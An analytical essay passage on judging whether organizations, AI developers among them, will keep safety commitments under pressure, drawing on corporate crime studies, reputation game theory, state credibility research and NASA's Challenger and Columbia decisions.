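In their study of convicted American companies, Baucus and Near found that poor performers were not prone to offend. Under the strain explanation of corporate crime, poor performers should offend most, because companies break the law when they cannot reach their goals honestly.

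Mishina and colleagues (2010) studied 194 large American manufacturers from 1990 to 1999 and found that the more prominent and financially successful ones were more likely to break the law, according to a press summary that the investment blogger Eddy Elfenbein (2009) posted. This finding is harder to reconcile with the strain explanation. High performers could rarely keep up their results, and the market punished the prominent ones most severely for falling short. A manager in that position could either accept certain punishment or cut corners and risk getting caught.

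Part of this may come from detection, since famous companies attract more scrutiny. The two explanations are also compatible if pressure comes from the gap between an organization's results and what people expect of it. A company that grew by 40% last year can disappoint its investors by growing 20% this year. The companies in Caskey and Ozel's study were in a similar position, near a target that others had set for them.

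An organization with plenty of money can still be under pressure, because a record year often raises the next year's target. Cohn and Wardlaw's finding that extra cash reduced injuries is consistent with this, since a one-off tax break gives a company money without necessarily raising its target. A full bank account is therefore good evidence that an organization can afford its safety rules, but much weaker evidence that it will feel free to miss a target in order to follow them.

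### When the organization feels threatened

Severe pressure may also change how an organization makes decisions. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed research on individuals, groups and organizations and proposed that all three tend to become rigid under threat. According to this threat-rigidity thesis, they consider less information, concentrate control in fewer hands and fall back on what they have practised most.

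Rigidity can be useful. A fire crew at an ordinary house fire does better following a drill and one commander than holding a discussion. Rigidity becomes dangerous when the threat is unfamiliar, because the drill may not fit and the person who notices this may no longer have a say in what the crew does.

Later tests support some of this. Gladstein and Reilly (1985) ran groups through a management simulation and found that threat narrowed their use of information but did not concentrate control. Driskell and Salas (1991) found in an experiment that people under stress became more receptive to what their partners told them, even when they outranked those partners. The evidence for centralization therefore seems weaker than the evidence for narrowed use of information, at least in small groups. A large company, where a chief executive can take a decision away from a department, might behave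 differently.

A competing theory predicts that organizations take bigger risks when they fall short of a target. Audia and Greve (2006) tested the two theories against each other in Japanese shipbuilding. When performance was poor, small firms became less willing to expand their factories, but large firms did not pull back in the same way. Audia and Greve proposed that a small firm in trouble worries about survival, while a large one has enough reserves to keep concentrating on its target.

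An organization that becomes rigid under pressure falls back on its habits, which may or may not be cautious. A habit of stopping when a test fails will protect it, but if it has launched on schedule forty times in a row, the familiar response is to launch. A forecaster therefore needs to know what the organization does routinely, including when it is not under pressure. She should also check whether a junior engineer's warning could reach the people in charge when they have stopped reading most of their messages.

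### Matching an old pressure to a new one

Suppose we want to predict whether an AI developer will keep to its safety rules. For each kind of pressure, the table lists hypothetical episodes that would be informative, next to similar-sounding ones that would be much less informative.

| Expected pressure | Informative episode | Much less informative |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of money | It kept paying for safety tests while cutting other budgets | It paid for the tests in a year of record investment |
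| A rival ahead | It held back a product that customers could get elsewhere | It held back a product that nobody else could make |
| A deadline | It missed an announced date to finish its checks | It took its time when it had announced no date |
| High expectations | It accepted a disappointing quarter to keep a rule | It kept the rule while beating every forecast comfortably |

The size of the pressure also matters, and it should be measured against what the organization could spare. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue that turns down a $50 million contract gives up half a percent of that revenue. Its refusal is weak evidence about whether it would accept a delay that cost it a fifth of its revenue. A start-up that turned down the same contract might have been risking its survival.

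Pressures also tend to arrive together. A rival's launch can create a deadline, and missing the deadline can frighten investors. If an organization gave way under all of these at once, an observer cannot tell which one caused it, and should be cautious about predicting the same result when only one is present. If the organization held out, that is evidence that it can withstand each of them.

A forecaster has little evidence to go on when the new pressure differs from the old one. None of these researchers followed the same organizations from one kind of pressure to another, so nobody knows how well a company that resisted a budget squeeze will resist pressure from a rival. The banks that repeated their losses did so in two crises of much the same kind. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that an organization will give way at 40%, and would raise it to 50% on learning that it. gave way under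 similar pressure before. If the earlier pressure was of a different kind, she should raise her estimate less, perhaps to 43%, and say that this figure is a guess.

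## Working out how much one episode proves

When an organization keeps a promise under pressure, how much a forecaster should change her estimate depends on how likely an organization that gives way in a crisis would have been to do the same. Nearly every company keeps promises that require no sacrifice, so she learns very little when one more does.

### A record sheet

It helps to write down the same six facts about every episode before judging it. The table lists these facts, with invented details, for the coach company that paid for a hotel instead of sending out a tired driver.

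| What to record | The coach company's weekend |
|---|---|
| The pressure | Sixty stranded passengers, a holiday weekend and no fresh driver |
| What the safe choice would have cost | $9,000 for rooms and refunds, about a week's profit |
| What the company had promised | No driver works more than nine hours |
| What it did | Kept the driver off the road and paid for the hotel |
| Who could see it | The passengers, and anyone they told |
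| What else could explain it | The driver refused to go, or the insurer would not cover the trip |

The last row usually takes the most work. If the driver refused to go, the managers never had to choose, so the weekend is evidence about the driver. Bad acts need the same check, because a manager who sent the driver out may not have known how long the driver had been working.

The forecaster should fill in a separate sheet for each occasion before she looks at how it turned out. To weigh Amodei's claim about Anthropic's sacrifices, for example, she would have to know what the company gave up each time and what else it stood to gain.

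### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much an act proves. It is the probability of the act if the organization is one type, divided by the probability of the act if the organization is another. A ratio of 1 means the act isn't evidence for either type.

Suppose there are only two types of organization. One that "holds" usually keeps to its rules when doing so requires a sacrifice, and one that "bends" usually doesn't. A forecaster who knows nothing else gives even odds, or 1 to 1, that an organization is the type that holds.

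The organization then keeps an easy promise, such as publishing a safety report when it has nothing embarrassing to disclose. A holder would do this with probability 0.95 and a bender with probability 0.85. The ratio is 0.95/0.85, so the odds rise only to about 1.12 to 1.

Later the organization keeps a promise, delaying a product for three months while customers leave. An organization that holds under pressure would do that with probability 0.80, and one that bends would do it with probability 0.20. The episode therefore multiplies the odds that the organization holds by 4, to about 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance.

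Out of 100 holders and 100 benders, 95 holders and 85 benders would keep the easy promise. Of those, 76 holders and 17 benders would also keep the hard one. So 76 of the 93 organizations that keep both are holders.

Even if the organization has an 82% chance of being a holder, its chance of behaving well in crunch time could be lower, because the pressure may be worse than anything in its record. Suppose holders keep to their rules in crunch time with probability 0.6, and benders with probability 0.05. Then about 46 of the 76 holders and one of the 17 benders will do so, which is 47 out of 93, or roughly 50%.

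Without any record, the forecaster would have put the chance at about 33%. The two kept promises raised her forecast by 17 percentage points, nearly all of them from the one that took a sacrifice to keep. Further good episodes could add at most another ten points, because even an organization she knew to be a holder would have only a 60% chance. To go above 60%, she would need a reason to think crunch time will be easier on holders than she assumed.

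When a promise is easy to keep, such as publishing a routine report, breaking it is much stronger evidence than keeping it. Holders break such a promise 5% of the time and benders 15%, so a break lowers the odds that the organization is a holder from even to 1 to 3, or from a 50% chance to 25%.

Thirteen kept promises that were easy to keep would together shift the odds slightly more than one that was hard to keep. This result comes from multiplying the ratios, which assumes that each episode is separate evidence. But one stubborn head of safety might account for all thirteen, and if she has since left, they are not much help.

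Nobody has measured these probabilities for safety promises, so the forecaster has to guess them and should try more than one value. If benders keep the costly promise 40% of the time instead of 20%, the chance that the organization holds falls from 82% to 69%, and the forecast falls from 50% to 43%.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that an organization willing to give way under pressure would find too hard to imitate. The act must be harder for that organization than for one that would hold firm. Spending a lot of money isn't enough, because a rich company can pay for a safety institute whether or not it would give way.

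A holder and a bender lose the same sales by delaying a product. But the holder also cares about making the product safer, so it will accept a loss that a bender would refuse.

Whether a company is willing to give up control can show if it is a holder or a bender before any money is lost. Suppose a company is considering giving an outside inspector the power to block its releases. A holder expects to stop its dangerous products itself, so the inspector would rarely need to block one. A bender expects that it will someday want to release something the inspector would block, and the agreement could then cost it a lot of money.

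LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue in *How International Reputation Matters* that a state's past alliance violations help others predict its reliability only if unreliable states are more likely than reliable ones to commit such violations. If a country abandons an ally because it has itself been invaded, its other allies learn little, because a reliable country might well have done the same.

### When benders have a reason to behave well

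So far the example has assumed that each type behaves as it is naturally inclined to. But a bender may keep a costly promise so that people mistake it for a holder.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed this problem for someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. Anyone can claim to be reliable, so people become credible only through their actions, by repeatedly being accurate or useful. A hostile party can therefore earn trust while the stakes are low and betray it when they are high. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, summarize the result: an enemy has an incentive to act like a friend to get more opportunities, and the partnership lasts until one side exploits the other's trust.

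When a hostile party cheats depends on what it would lose by cheating. A contractor, for example, might do a small job honestly because cheating would make him an extra $100,000 but lose him later work worth $5 million. He cheats when his long list of satisfied customers gets him a job on which cheating would bring him $8 million.

#### Kreps and Wilson's chain store

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, worked out how long such imitation lasts. Their example concerns aggression instead of safety, but the same reasoning applies to any behaviour that requires a sacrifice now and impresses people later.

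A chain store has a monopoly in many towns, and in each town one rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival enters, the chain can fight it with deep price cuts or share the market. A weak chain loses money by fighting, while a strong one would rather fight than share. Either chain does best if the rival stays away.

The economist Reinhard Selten had shown that a chain should never fight its rivals if everyone knows it is weak. It has no reason to fight the last rival, because there are no later rivals to deter, so the last rival will enter whatever happened before. The chain therefore has no reason to fight the second-last rival either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one.

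Kreps and Wilson added a little doubt about whether the chain is weak. In their main example, rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is strong, and a rival enters if it thinks the chance of a fight is below one half. A weak chain would now fight any early rival that entered, because a single surrender would reveal its weakness and bring in all the others. Early rivals expect this and stay away.

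The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how likely a weak chain would be to fight if a rival entered, and how a fight would change the belief that the chain is strong.

| Rivals left, including this one | Chance that a weak chain fights | Likelihood ratio of a fight | Belief that the chain is strong, before and after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 100% | 1 | 10%, 10% |
| Four | 78% | 1.3 | 10%, 12.5% |
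| Three | 33% | 3 | 10%, 25% |
| Two | 33% | 3 | 25%, 50% |
| One | 0% | Unlimited | 50%, 100% |

(With four rivals left, the next one still stays away, which is why the belief is still 10% when three are left.)

A fight early in the game doesn't show whether the chain is strong or weak, even though fighting is expensive, because both types would fight. Near the end, a weak chain has less future business to protect and starts to give in. A fight then becomes some evidence that the chain is strong, but it isn't proof until the last round.

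With more than ten rivals to go, if rivals see even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong, that is enough to make a weak chain fight and to keep the rivals away. When nobody enters a town, the rivals also learn nothing about whether the chain is strong. Similarly, a company may have a spotless record because nobody has tested its promises.

In the model, a single surrender proves that the chain is weak, since a strong chain never surrenders. Kreps and Wilson admit that they chose assumptions that favor this result, and that reputation is powerful partly because it is so fragile. They also concede that their results depend heavily on what the rivals believe at the start, which game theory cannot supply. Real organizations that mean well sometimes fail anyway, so holders in the earlier example break a fifth of their costly promises.

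#### What changes with patience and the end in sight

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions with many degrees of toughness instead of two types. At each point in their model, firms above a certain threshold of toughness fight. The threshold rises as fewer markets remain, so a late fight is evidence of more toughness than an early one. Rivals learn from past conduct only because they are unsure what kind of firm they face.

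In this model a good reputation is worth more if the company can use it often and soon, so a company that expects to deal with the same regulators and customers for years has a strong reason to behave well, whatever its type. An impatient company has less reason to pretend. Suppose Kreps and Wilson's chain earns 2 each time a rival stays away and loses 1 each time it fights. If it values the next round less than a third as much as the current one, a weak chain gives in at the first challenge. So a company that kept an expensive promise when it badly needed cash has given better evidence than one that could wait for its reward.

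Crunch time could resemble the last round of a repeated game. A company might expect to win so decisively that it no longer needs anyone's trust, or fear that it will go out of business unless it breaks its rules. In either case, its reputation matters much less to it than before. If it behaved well for years only to protect that reputation, it has little reason to continue.

If a company expects no last round, it may keep its promises indefinitely out of self-interest. Milgrom and Roberts show that, with an unlimited future, very different patterns of behaviour can each be stable, including always fighting and never fighting. A bender's good record can then be a good guide to its conduct for as long as it needs people to trust it.

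Treating a company as one type is a simplification. Milgrom and Roberts point out that a firm contains many people with their own preferences and information, so its choices may not follow a single aim. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) drops the assumption that some types are immune to temptation, so every type would gain by betraying trust and they differ only in how much. When the player with the reputation does as well as it can, its behaviour still changes over time, so even the better types don't simply repeat what they did before.

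#### The example with imitation

Suppose benders keep the costly promise with probability 0.60 instead of 0.20, because they want the trust it will bring. Holders still keep it with probability 0.80, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.33.

Of the 200 organizations, 76 holders and 51 benders now keep both promises, so the chance that an organization with this record is a holder is about 60%, down from 82%. The forecast for crunch time falls from 50% to about 38%, only five points above the forecast with no record at all. The organization did the same things and gave up just as much to do them, and the only difference is why a bender might have done them.

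### Do people really imitate?

Baghirov and Giritligil (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, tested this kind of reputation-building with money at stake. In each round, a computer picked green or blue, and a hired player saw the pick and then chose a colour. The employer gained when the two matched. A "good" player also wanted them to match, while a "bad" one earned more by choosing blue every time. Only one hired player in ten was good, and the employer could stop hiring after any of the three rounds.

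When the computer picked blue, both types of player wanted to choose blue, so the employer learned nothing from the choice. The employer could learn something about the player when the computer picked green, because a bad player had to give up money to choose green.

Baghirov and Giritligil varied how the stakes grew from round to round. The table gives the theoretical predictions for a green first round, starting from a 10% chance that the player is good.

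| Stakes | Share of the total in the first round | Chance that a bad player chooses green | Belief that the player is good after green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in each round | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| Double each round | 14% | 22% | 33% |
| Triple each round | 8% | 89% | 11% |

When every round has the same stakes, a bad player gains too much from cheating immediately to wait, so one honest choice shows that a player is good. If the stakes triple each round, nearly every bad player behaves well at first. A player who has passed two tests then still has only a one-in-three chance of being good, and the final round holds 69% of the total stakes.

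In the experiment, players worked harder to protect their reputation when the stakes started smaller, and employers earned more than they did with equal stakes. Each pattern of stakes had only one group of 20 people, so differences between the groups could explain some of these results. The direction of the results still matches the theory and suggests that ordinary people understand the value of behaving well while little is at stake.

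Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, studied pairs who played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and could move money between the rounds. They explain that when more of the money is in the second round, selfish players are more willing to cooperate in the first, so early cooperation predicts less. If the first round is worth almost nothing, players give up almost nothing by cooperating in it, so their cooperation is little evidence of what they will do next. Pairs earned most when about 40% of the money was in the first round, which was enough to make early cooperation meaningful while leaving more to gain later.

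Starting with small stakes doesn't always hide a partner's type for long. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who jointly decide how much to risk and raise the stakes over time, and the good and bad types separate quickly. How long a bender keeps pretending to be a good type therefore depends on the details of the relationship, which is a reason to treat the 0.60 in the example as one possibility among several.

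Imitation is good for the public while it lasts. Baghirov and Giritligil, following Morris (2001), call this the "discipline effect", because bad players who want a good reputation do what their employer wants. A regulator may be happy with safe conduct whatever the reason, but scrutiny also makes forecasting harder because it leads good and bad types to behave alike. Such imitation could be part of why companies committed fewer violations under a monitor and more after the monitor left.

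A forecaster should therefore look for episodes in which a bender had little reason to pretend. The best are those the organization didn't expect outsiders to discover, such as an internal decision that came out years later in a lawsuit. An AI developer that announces it is withholding a model gets credit immediately, but one that quietly misses a launch date to finish its tests gets none unless somebody finds out. Episodes with stakes close to those of crunch time are also stronger evidence, because a bender that was building trust to exploit when more was at stake would have had less reason to keep waiting.

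### The dispute about states

Governments have long had to predict how their opponents will act in a crisis, and scholars disagree about whether past conduct helps. President Truman defended American intervention in Korea partly by arguing that doing nothing would invite aggression elsewhere. That argument assumes that other governments watch who backs down and infer what will happen next time.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press rejects the "past actions" theory, in which leaders judge a threat by the opponent's record, in favour of a "current calculus" theory, in which they judge it by the opponent's present power and interests. In *The Credibility of Power*, he examined German decisions during the crises of the 1930s and found that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. The Allies'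 history of keeping or breaking commitments did not drive those judgments.

If Press is right, most past episodes have a likelihood ratio close to 1 once an observer knows the opponent's power and interests, because anyone in the same position would probably have done the same thing.

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) replied that a country's past actions matter largely because they shape others' estimates of its interests. If a country gives up an island without a fight, others conclude that it doesn't care much about islands. In the next crisis, their leaders may say that the country has little interest in the matter without mentioning why they think so. A historian who reads only the papers from that crisis would then miss the influence of the earlier retreat.

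Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 fits this account. Its foreign minister had concluded from Britain's conduct since the 1956 Suez crisis, most recently in Rhodesia, that Britain would negotiate over colonial questions rather than use force. The Argentines drew on that history before they invaded, but during the crisis they mostly repeated that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight.

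To test the general claim, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a dataset of 2,332 military incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, and reduced the effect by a tenth each year until it disappeared after a decade.

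A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some of that difference arose because some countries get into more disputes of every kind. After allowing for this, and for military strength, alliances, distance and type of government, the risk was still more than twice as high. The effect also appeared in a second dataset and in comparisons of the same pair of countries over time.

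Countries with no military victory in the previous ten years were 50% more likely to be challenged than countries that had won one the year before. Countries that had watched a retreat also seemed to learn from it, but less than the country that had gained from it. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the original challenger, the increase in risk after a retreat fell from over 100% to about 60%.

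The type of dispute mattered far more. A country that had backed down over territory the previous year was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect could have been due to chance. Replacing the leader who had backed down made no detectable difference.

Other studies have had similar results. In War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite findings that countries which honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms, and that governments which make concessions to separatists face more demands. A sceptic replying there agreed that a country's record probably has some influence, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. More recently, *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*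 described growing agreement that both states and leaders have reputations.

#### What carries over to companies

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make the stronger case that governments use the past, but they did not measure whether governments that use it predict well. Argentina expected no war because of Britain's record, and it was wrong. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures describe how challengers respond to a country's past, so a forecaster can't use "fifteen times" or "twice" as a likelihood ratio for a company.

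The incentives also differ. A state that stands firm may gain directly from its reputation by deterring challengers. A company that keeps a safety rule gains only if customers, investors, staff or regulators reward it, and some of them may prefer the riskier product.

Press's argument is still a good reason to start from the base rate for companies under the same pressure. But a company's own record can improve a prediction based on its present circumstances, as it did for the banks.

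The contrast between territorial and other disputes is another reason to look for past episodes that involved the same kind of act, as well as the same kind of pressure. If a company has always paid its suppliers on time, even when short of cash, that is some evidence of how it treats debts, but little evidence of whether it will delay an unsafe product.

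## Reading how the decision was made: NASA in 1986 and 2003

A forecaster learns more from an episode when she can see how the organization reached its decision, because she can then judge the decision without relying on its outcome. Few organizations disclose that much. NASA, the American space agency, did so after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, and again after it lost Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* covers the first accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) covers the second and compares the two.

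### How NASA came to accept burnt O-rings

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint between segments. If hot gas got past both, it could burn through the casing and destroy the vehicle. The designers did not expect the gas to touch the rings at all.

A test in 1977 showed that ignition pressure bent the joint open instead of squeezing it shut as designed. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called the design unacceptable and warned in a memo of "catastrophic failure". Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, thought the problem was minor. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memo, or to a second one a year later.

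On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded 0.053 inches of one of the two O-rings in a booster joint. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not seal once the joint had bent, and reclassified the joint as a part without a backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement about a week before the next launch. Managers continued to treat the second ring as a backup.

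After gas burned more rings in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could never burn away more than 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying. Then, during a launch in April 1985, gas burned away 0.171 inches of one ring, nearly twice the supposed maximum. That ring, in the joint at the rocket's nozzle, had never sealed, and the gas had begun to burn the ring behind it.

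Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded in July 1985 with a launch constraint. Under NASA's rules, this barred the shuttle from flying until somebody had solved the problem or shown why it would not recur. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. The two levels of management above him did not know it existed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because earlier departures did no visible harm. It has four steps, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes it:

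1. Something happens that the design forbids, such as gas burning a ring.
2. Engineers study the damage, decide that the part can tolerate it, make a small fix and carry on.
3. They now expect the damage, so when it returns they take it as a sign that they understand the part.
4. Worse damage occurs without causing a disaster. It becomes part of the experience on which the next review relies, and the limit moves up.

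A standard can fall without anyone proposing to lower it, because each decision looks reasonable in light of the one before it. The fixes can also add to the damage. To make sure the rings sealed, NASA raised the air pressure it used to test the joints, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that kept hot gas away from the rings. The joints between segments were damaged on one of the first nine flights, and on more than half of the flights after the change.

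### The night before Challenger

The coldest launch so far had been in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). Afterwards, engineers found soot "just like coal" between the two rings of one joint. Thiokol then tested how well the rubber sprang back. At 100°F a ring stayed in contact with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

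On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature would be about 26°F at launch time the next morning. The conference call they arranged with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

Mulloy disagreed, and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, replied that the cold flight had produced far more soot, but he said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked to.

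Mulloy reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. He later told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words, but that his point was about procedure, because Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it.

Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The senior manager in the room then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

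#### Who had to prove what

Before an ordinary launch, Thiokol had to convince Marshall that its rockets were ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he noticed the reversal only several days later.

The data that evening were too thin to show whether the rings would hold or fail at 26°F. With data that thin, the shuttle stays on the ground if the engineers have to prove that flying is safe, and it launches if they have to prove that flying is dangerous. An observer who knows which side has to prove its case can often predict the decision before hearing the evidence.

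NASA and Thiokol had better evidence than they realized. They looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The commission added the flights without damage. The rings between the segments had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. It is easy to make the same mistake with any organization's record by leaving out the episodes in which nothing went wrong.

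#### Where the objection stopped

Mulloy's superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell the next level of management about the dispute. At about 11:30 p.m. the two men telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, because rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the issue belonged to his level and had been resolved there. Aldrich and three other senior officials told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said NASA would not have launched if they had known.

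### What NASA changed, and why it did not last

Vaughan said in Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* that NASA changed its technology, procedures and way of making decisions after 1986, but its culture stayed the same. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had gradually undone many of the reforms. Under pressure from the White House and Congress to save money, they handed more work to contractors and cut the staff who oversaw them. The remaining safety engineers depended on the program they were supposed to check, and one person held at least three safety jobs.

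Schedule pressure, which had helped cause the first accident, also returned. In 1986 the House Committee on Science and Technology blamed unsafe launch operations partly on NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year. By 2002 the agency was trying to meet a date for finishing part of the International Space Station.

After Challenger, NASA flew 87 missions without a major accident, which made the reforms seem less necessary. The number of changes it had made also gave people confidence that the system was safe. One reform worked against its purpose. NASA had begun to label problems "in-family" if they lay within past experience and "out-of-family" if they did not, so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. As a result, known problems that kept coming back got less attention. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected its own recommendations to lose their effect in a similar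 way if they relied on vigilance, which "will inevitably dissipate over time".

### Foam, the space station and the missing pictures

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, but on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged more than 300 of the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat. Two years later, a piece 19 inches long fell from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the tank joined the shuttle. Managers declared that problem resolved once technicians had repaired the tiles, although nobody had stopped the foam from coming off.

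In 1988 NASA still took debris strikes seriously. After debris from a booster hit Atlantis, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile and may have kept the heat from burning through. By 1993 managers were closing foam problems as "in-family". The ramp shed foam on 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, and NASA found two of those cases only after the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked it to look.

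In October 2002 a chunk about a foot long broke off the ramp and struck a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted managers to classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required an answer before the next launch. Managers had done so for every earlier ramp loss they knew about. This time they asked for a study by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well.

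The case for flying was based largely on past success. Managers saw a slide with the incorrect claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the area would lose no foam, but the board later found that the ramp had lost foam on about 10% of flights.

A long delay would have kept the space station's crew in orbit beyond a 180-day limit and endangered the February 2004 launch of Node 2, a section of the station. The board concluded that this schedule appeared to have influenced the decision. It also found that engineers had grown used to foam loss, so the schedule may not have been the only cause.

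Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers saw the strike on video the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. Contractor engineers classed the strike as "out-of-family", according to a NASA case study (2011).

Spaceflight Now reported that NASA's staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and that the board counted at least eight other missed chances to discover the damage. Managers cancelled a request that Kennedy engineers had made to the Defense Department, and apologized that it had not gone through proper channels. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reports that an official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency.

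Managers told the team studying the strike to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures, without explaining how. The team could have done so by showing that the wing was badly damaged, but it needed the pictures to know that. As in 1986, engineers had to prove the danger, and this time managers also refused them the pictures they needed to prove it.

Linda Ham, who led the team managing the mission, repeatedly said that foam was a maintenance issue. She was also due to manage the next shuttle launch, which a serious finding would have delayed. When the engineers presented an incomplete analysis, another manager gave Ham's team a short spoken summary that left out the uncertainties. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February. The board described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew if NASA had known about the damage in time.

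In 1986, 34 people held a single call. They had no procedure for reconsidering a launch the night before, so they fell back on the format of their formal reviews, much as the threat-rigidity thesis would predict. In 2003, engineers at several centres had two weeks and exchanged ideas freely by e-mail. More time and more open discussion among engineers did not help, because the managers had already classified the problem as harmless.

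### Gambling or following the rules?

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on management. It concluded that Thiokol's managers, at Marshall's urging, had overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the flights that had damaged rings to Russian roulette.

Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), finding that the apparent violations, including the waivers, followed NASA's own rules, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the engineers' repeated fixes had seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning safely. Vaughan added in *System Effects* that every mission had anomalies, so one more did not seem like a sign of danger.

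The Columbia board agreed with Vaughan and objected to Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette, because someone playing it knows he might die. But this is not independent support, since Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the board's report, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

Her account fits the foam better than the O-rings. The board found no documents showing growing alarm about foam, while the Rogers Commission found many about the O-rings. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if Thiokol did not set up a team to fix the joint. Thiokol set up the team, but in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the team's lack of support with the word "HELP!". Ebeling told colleagues that the company should not ship any more motors until it had solved the problem.

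The people who knew the joint best did not regard burnt rings as normal. Normalization can explain why the official assessment of the risk drifted, but not why their objections had so little influence. The commission's explanation is still useful for that. Thiokol wanted to please its customer, and managers had the power to end the argument.

The disagreement affects the forecast. If reckless individuals caused the first accident, replacing them should have helped. If ordinary managers were following a bad process, their successors would probably follow it too. Different managers did much the same thing 17 years later, which favours Vaughan, although one repetition is not enough to settle it. The banks also repeated their losses, whether or not they had changed their chief executive.

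### What an observer can look for

Repeated waivers for the same problem are a warning sign when nothing has changed between them. An observer should also check how problems come to be marked as closed. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem although nobody had solved it. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, was asked why and answered, "Because I was asked to do it". Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was a clerical error.

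Organizations can have good reasons to change a safety limit, such as a new test. Raising the limit only after something has crossed it is more worrying. When a prediction fails, it also helps to check what else depended on it. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that Thiokol had used the same kind of analysis for the nozzle joint and for the joints between segments. Once the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA had reason to doubt it for the segment joints, but Mulloy had put no constraint on those.

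An observer can find where dissent stops by comparing what different levels of the organization heard about the same problem. After the cold launch of January 1985, Marshall's managers received an 18-page briefing that listed low temperature as a concern. The version that reached headquarters was a single page that did not mention temperature.

Schedules are harder to interpret. NASA did not always put the launch date first, and it sometimes grounded the shuttle for months, for example over faulty wiring. It put the date first mainly when it had already labelled a problem as minor. It helps to check whether the analysis is due before or after the decision that depends on it.

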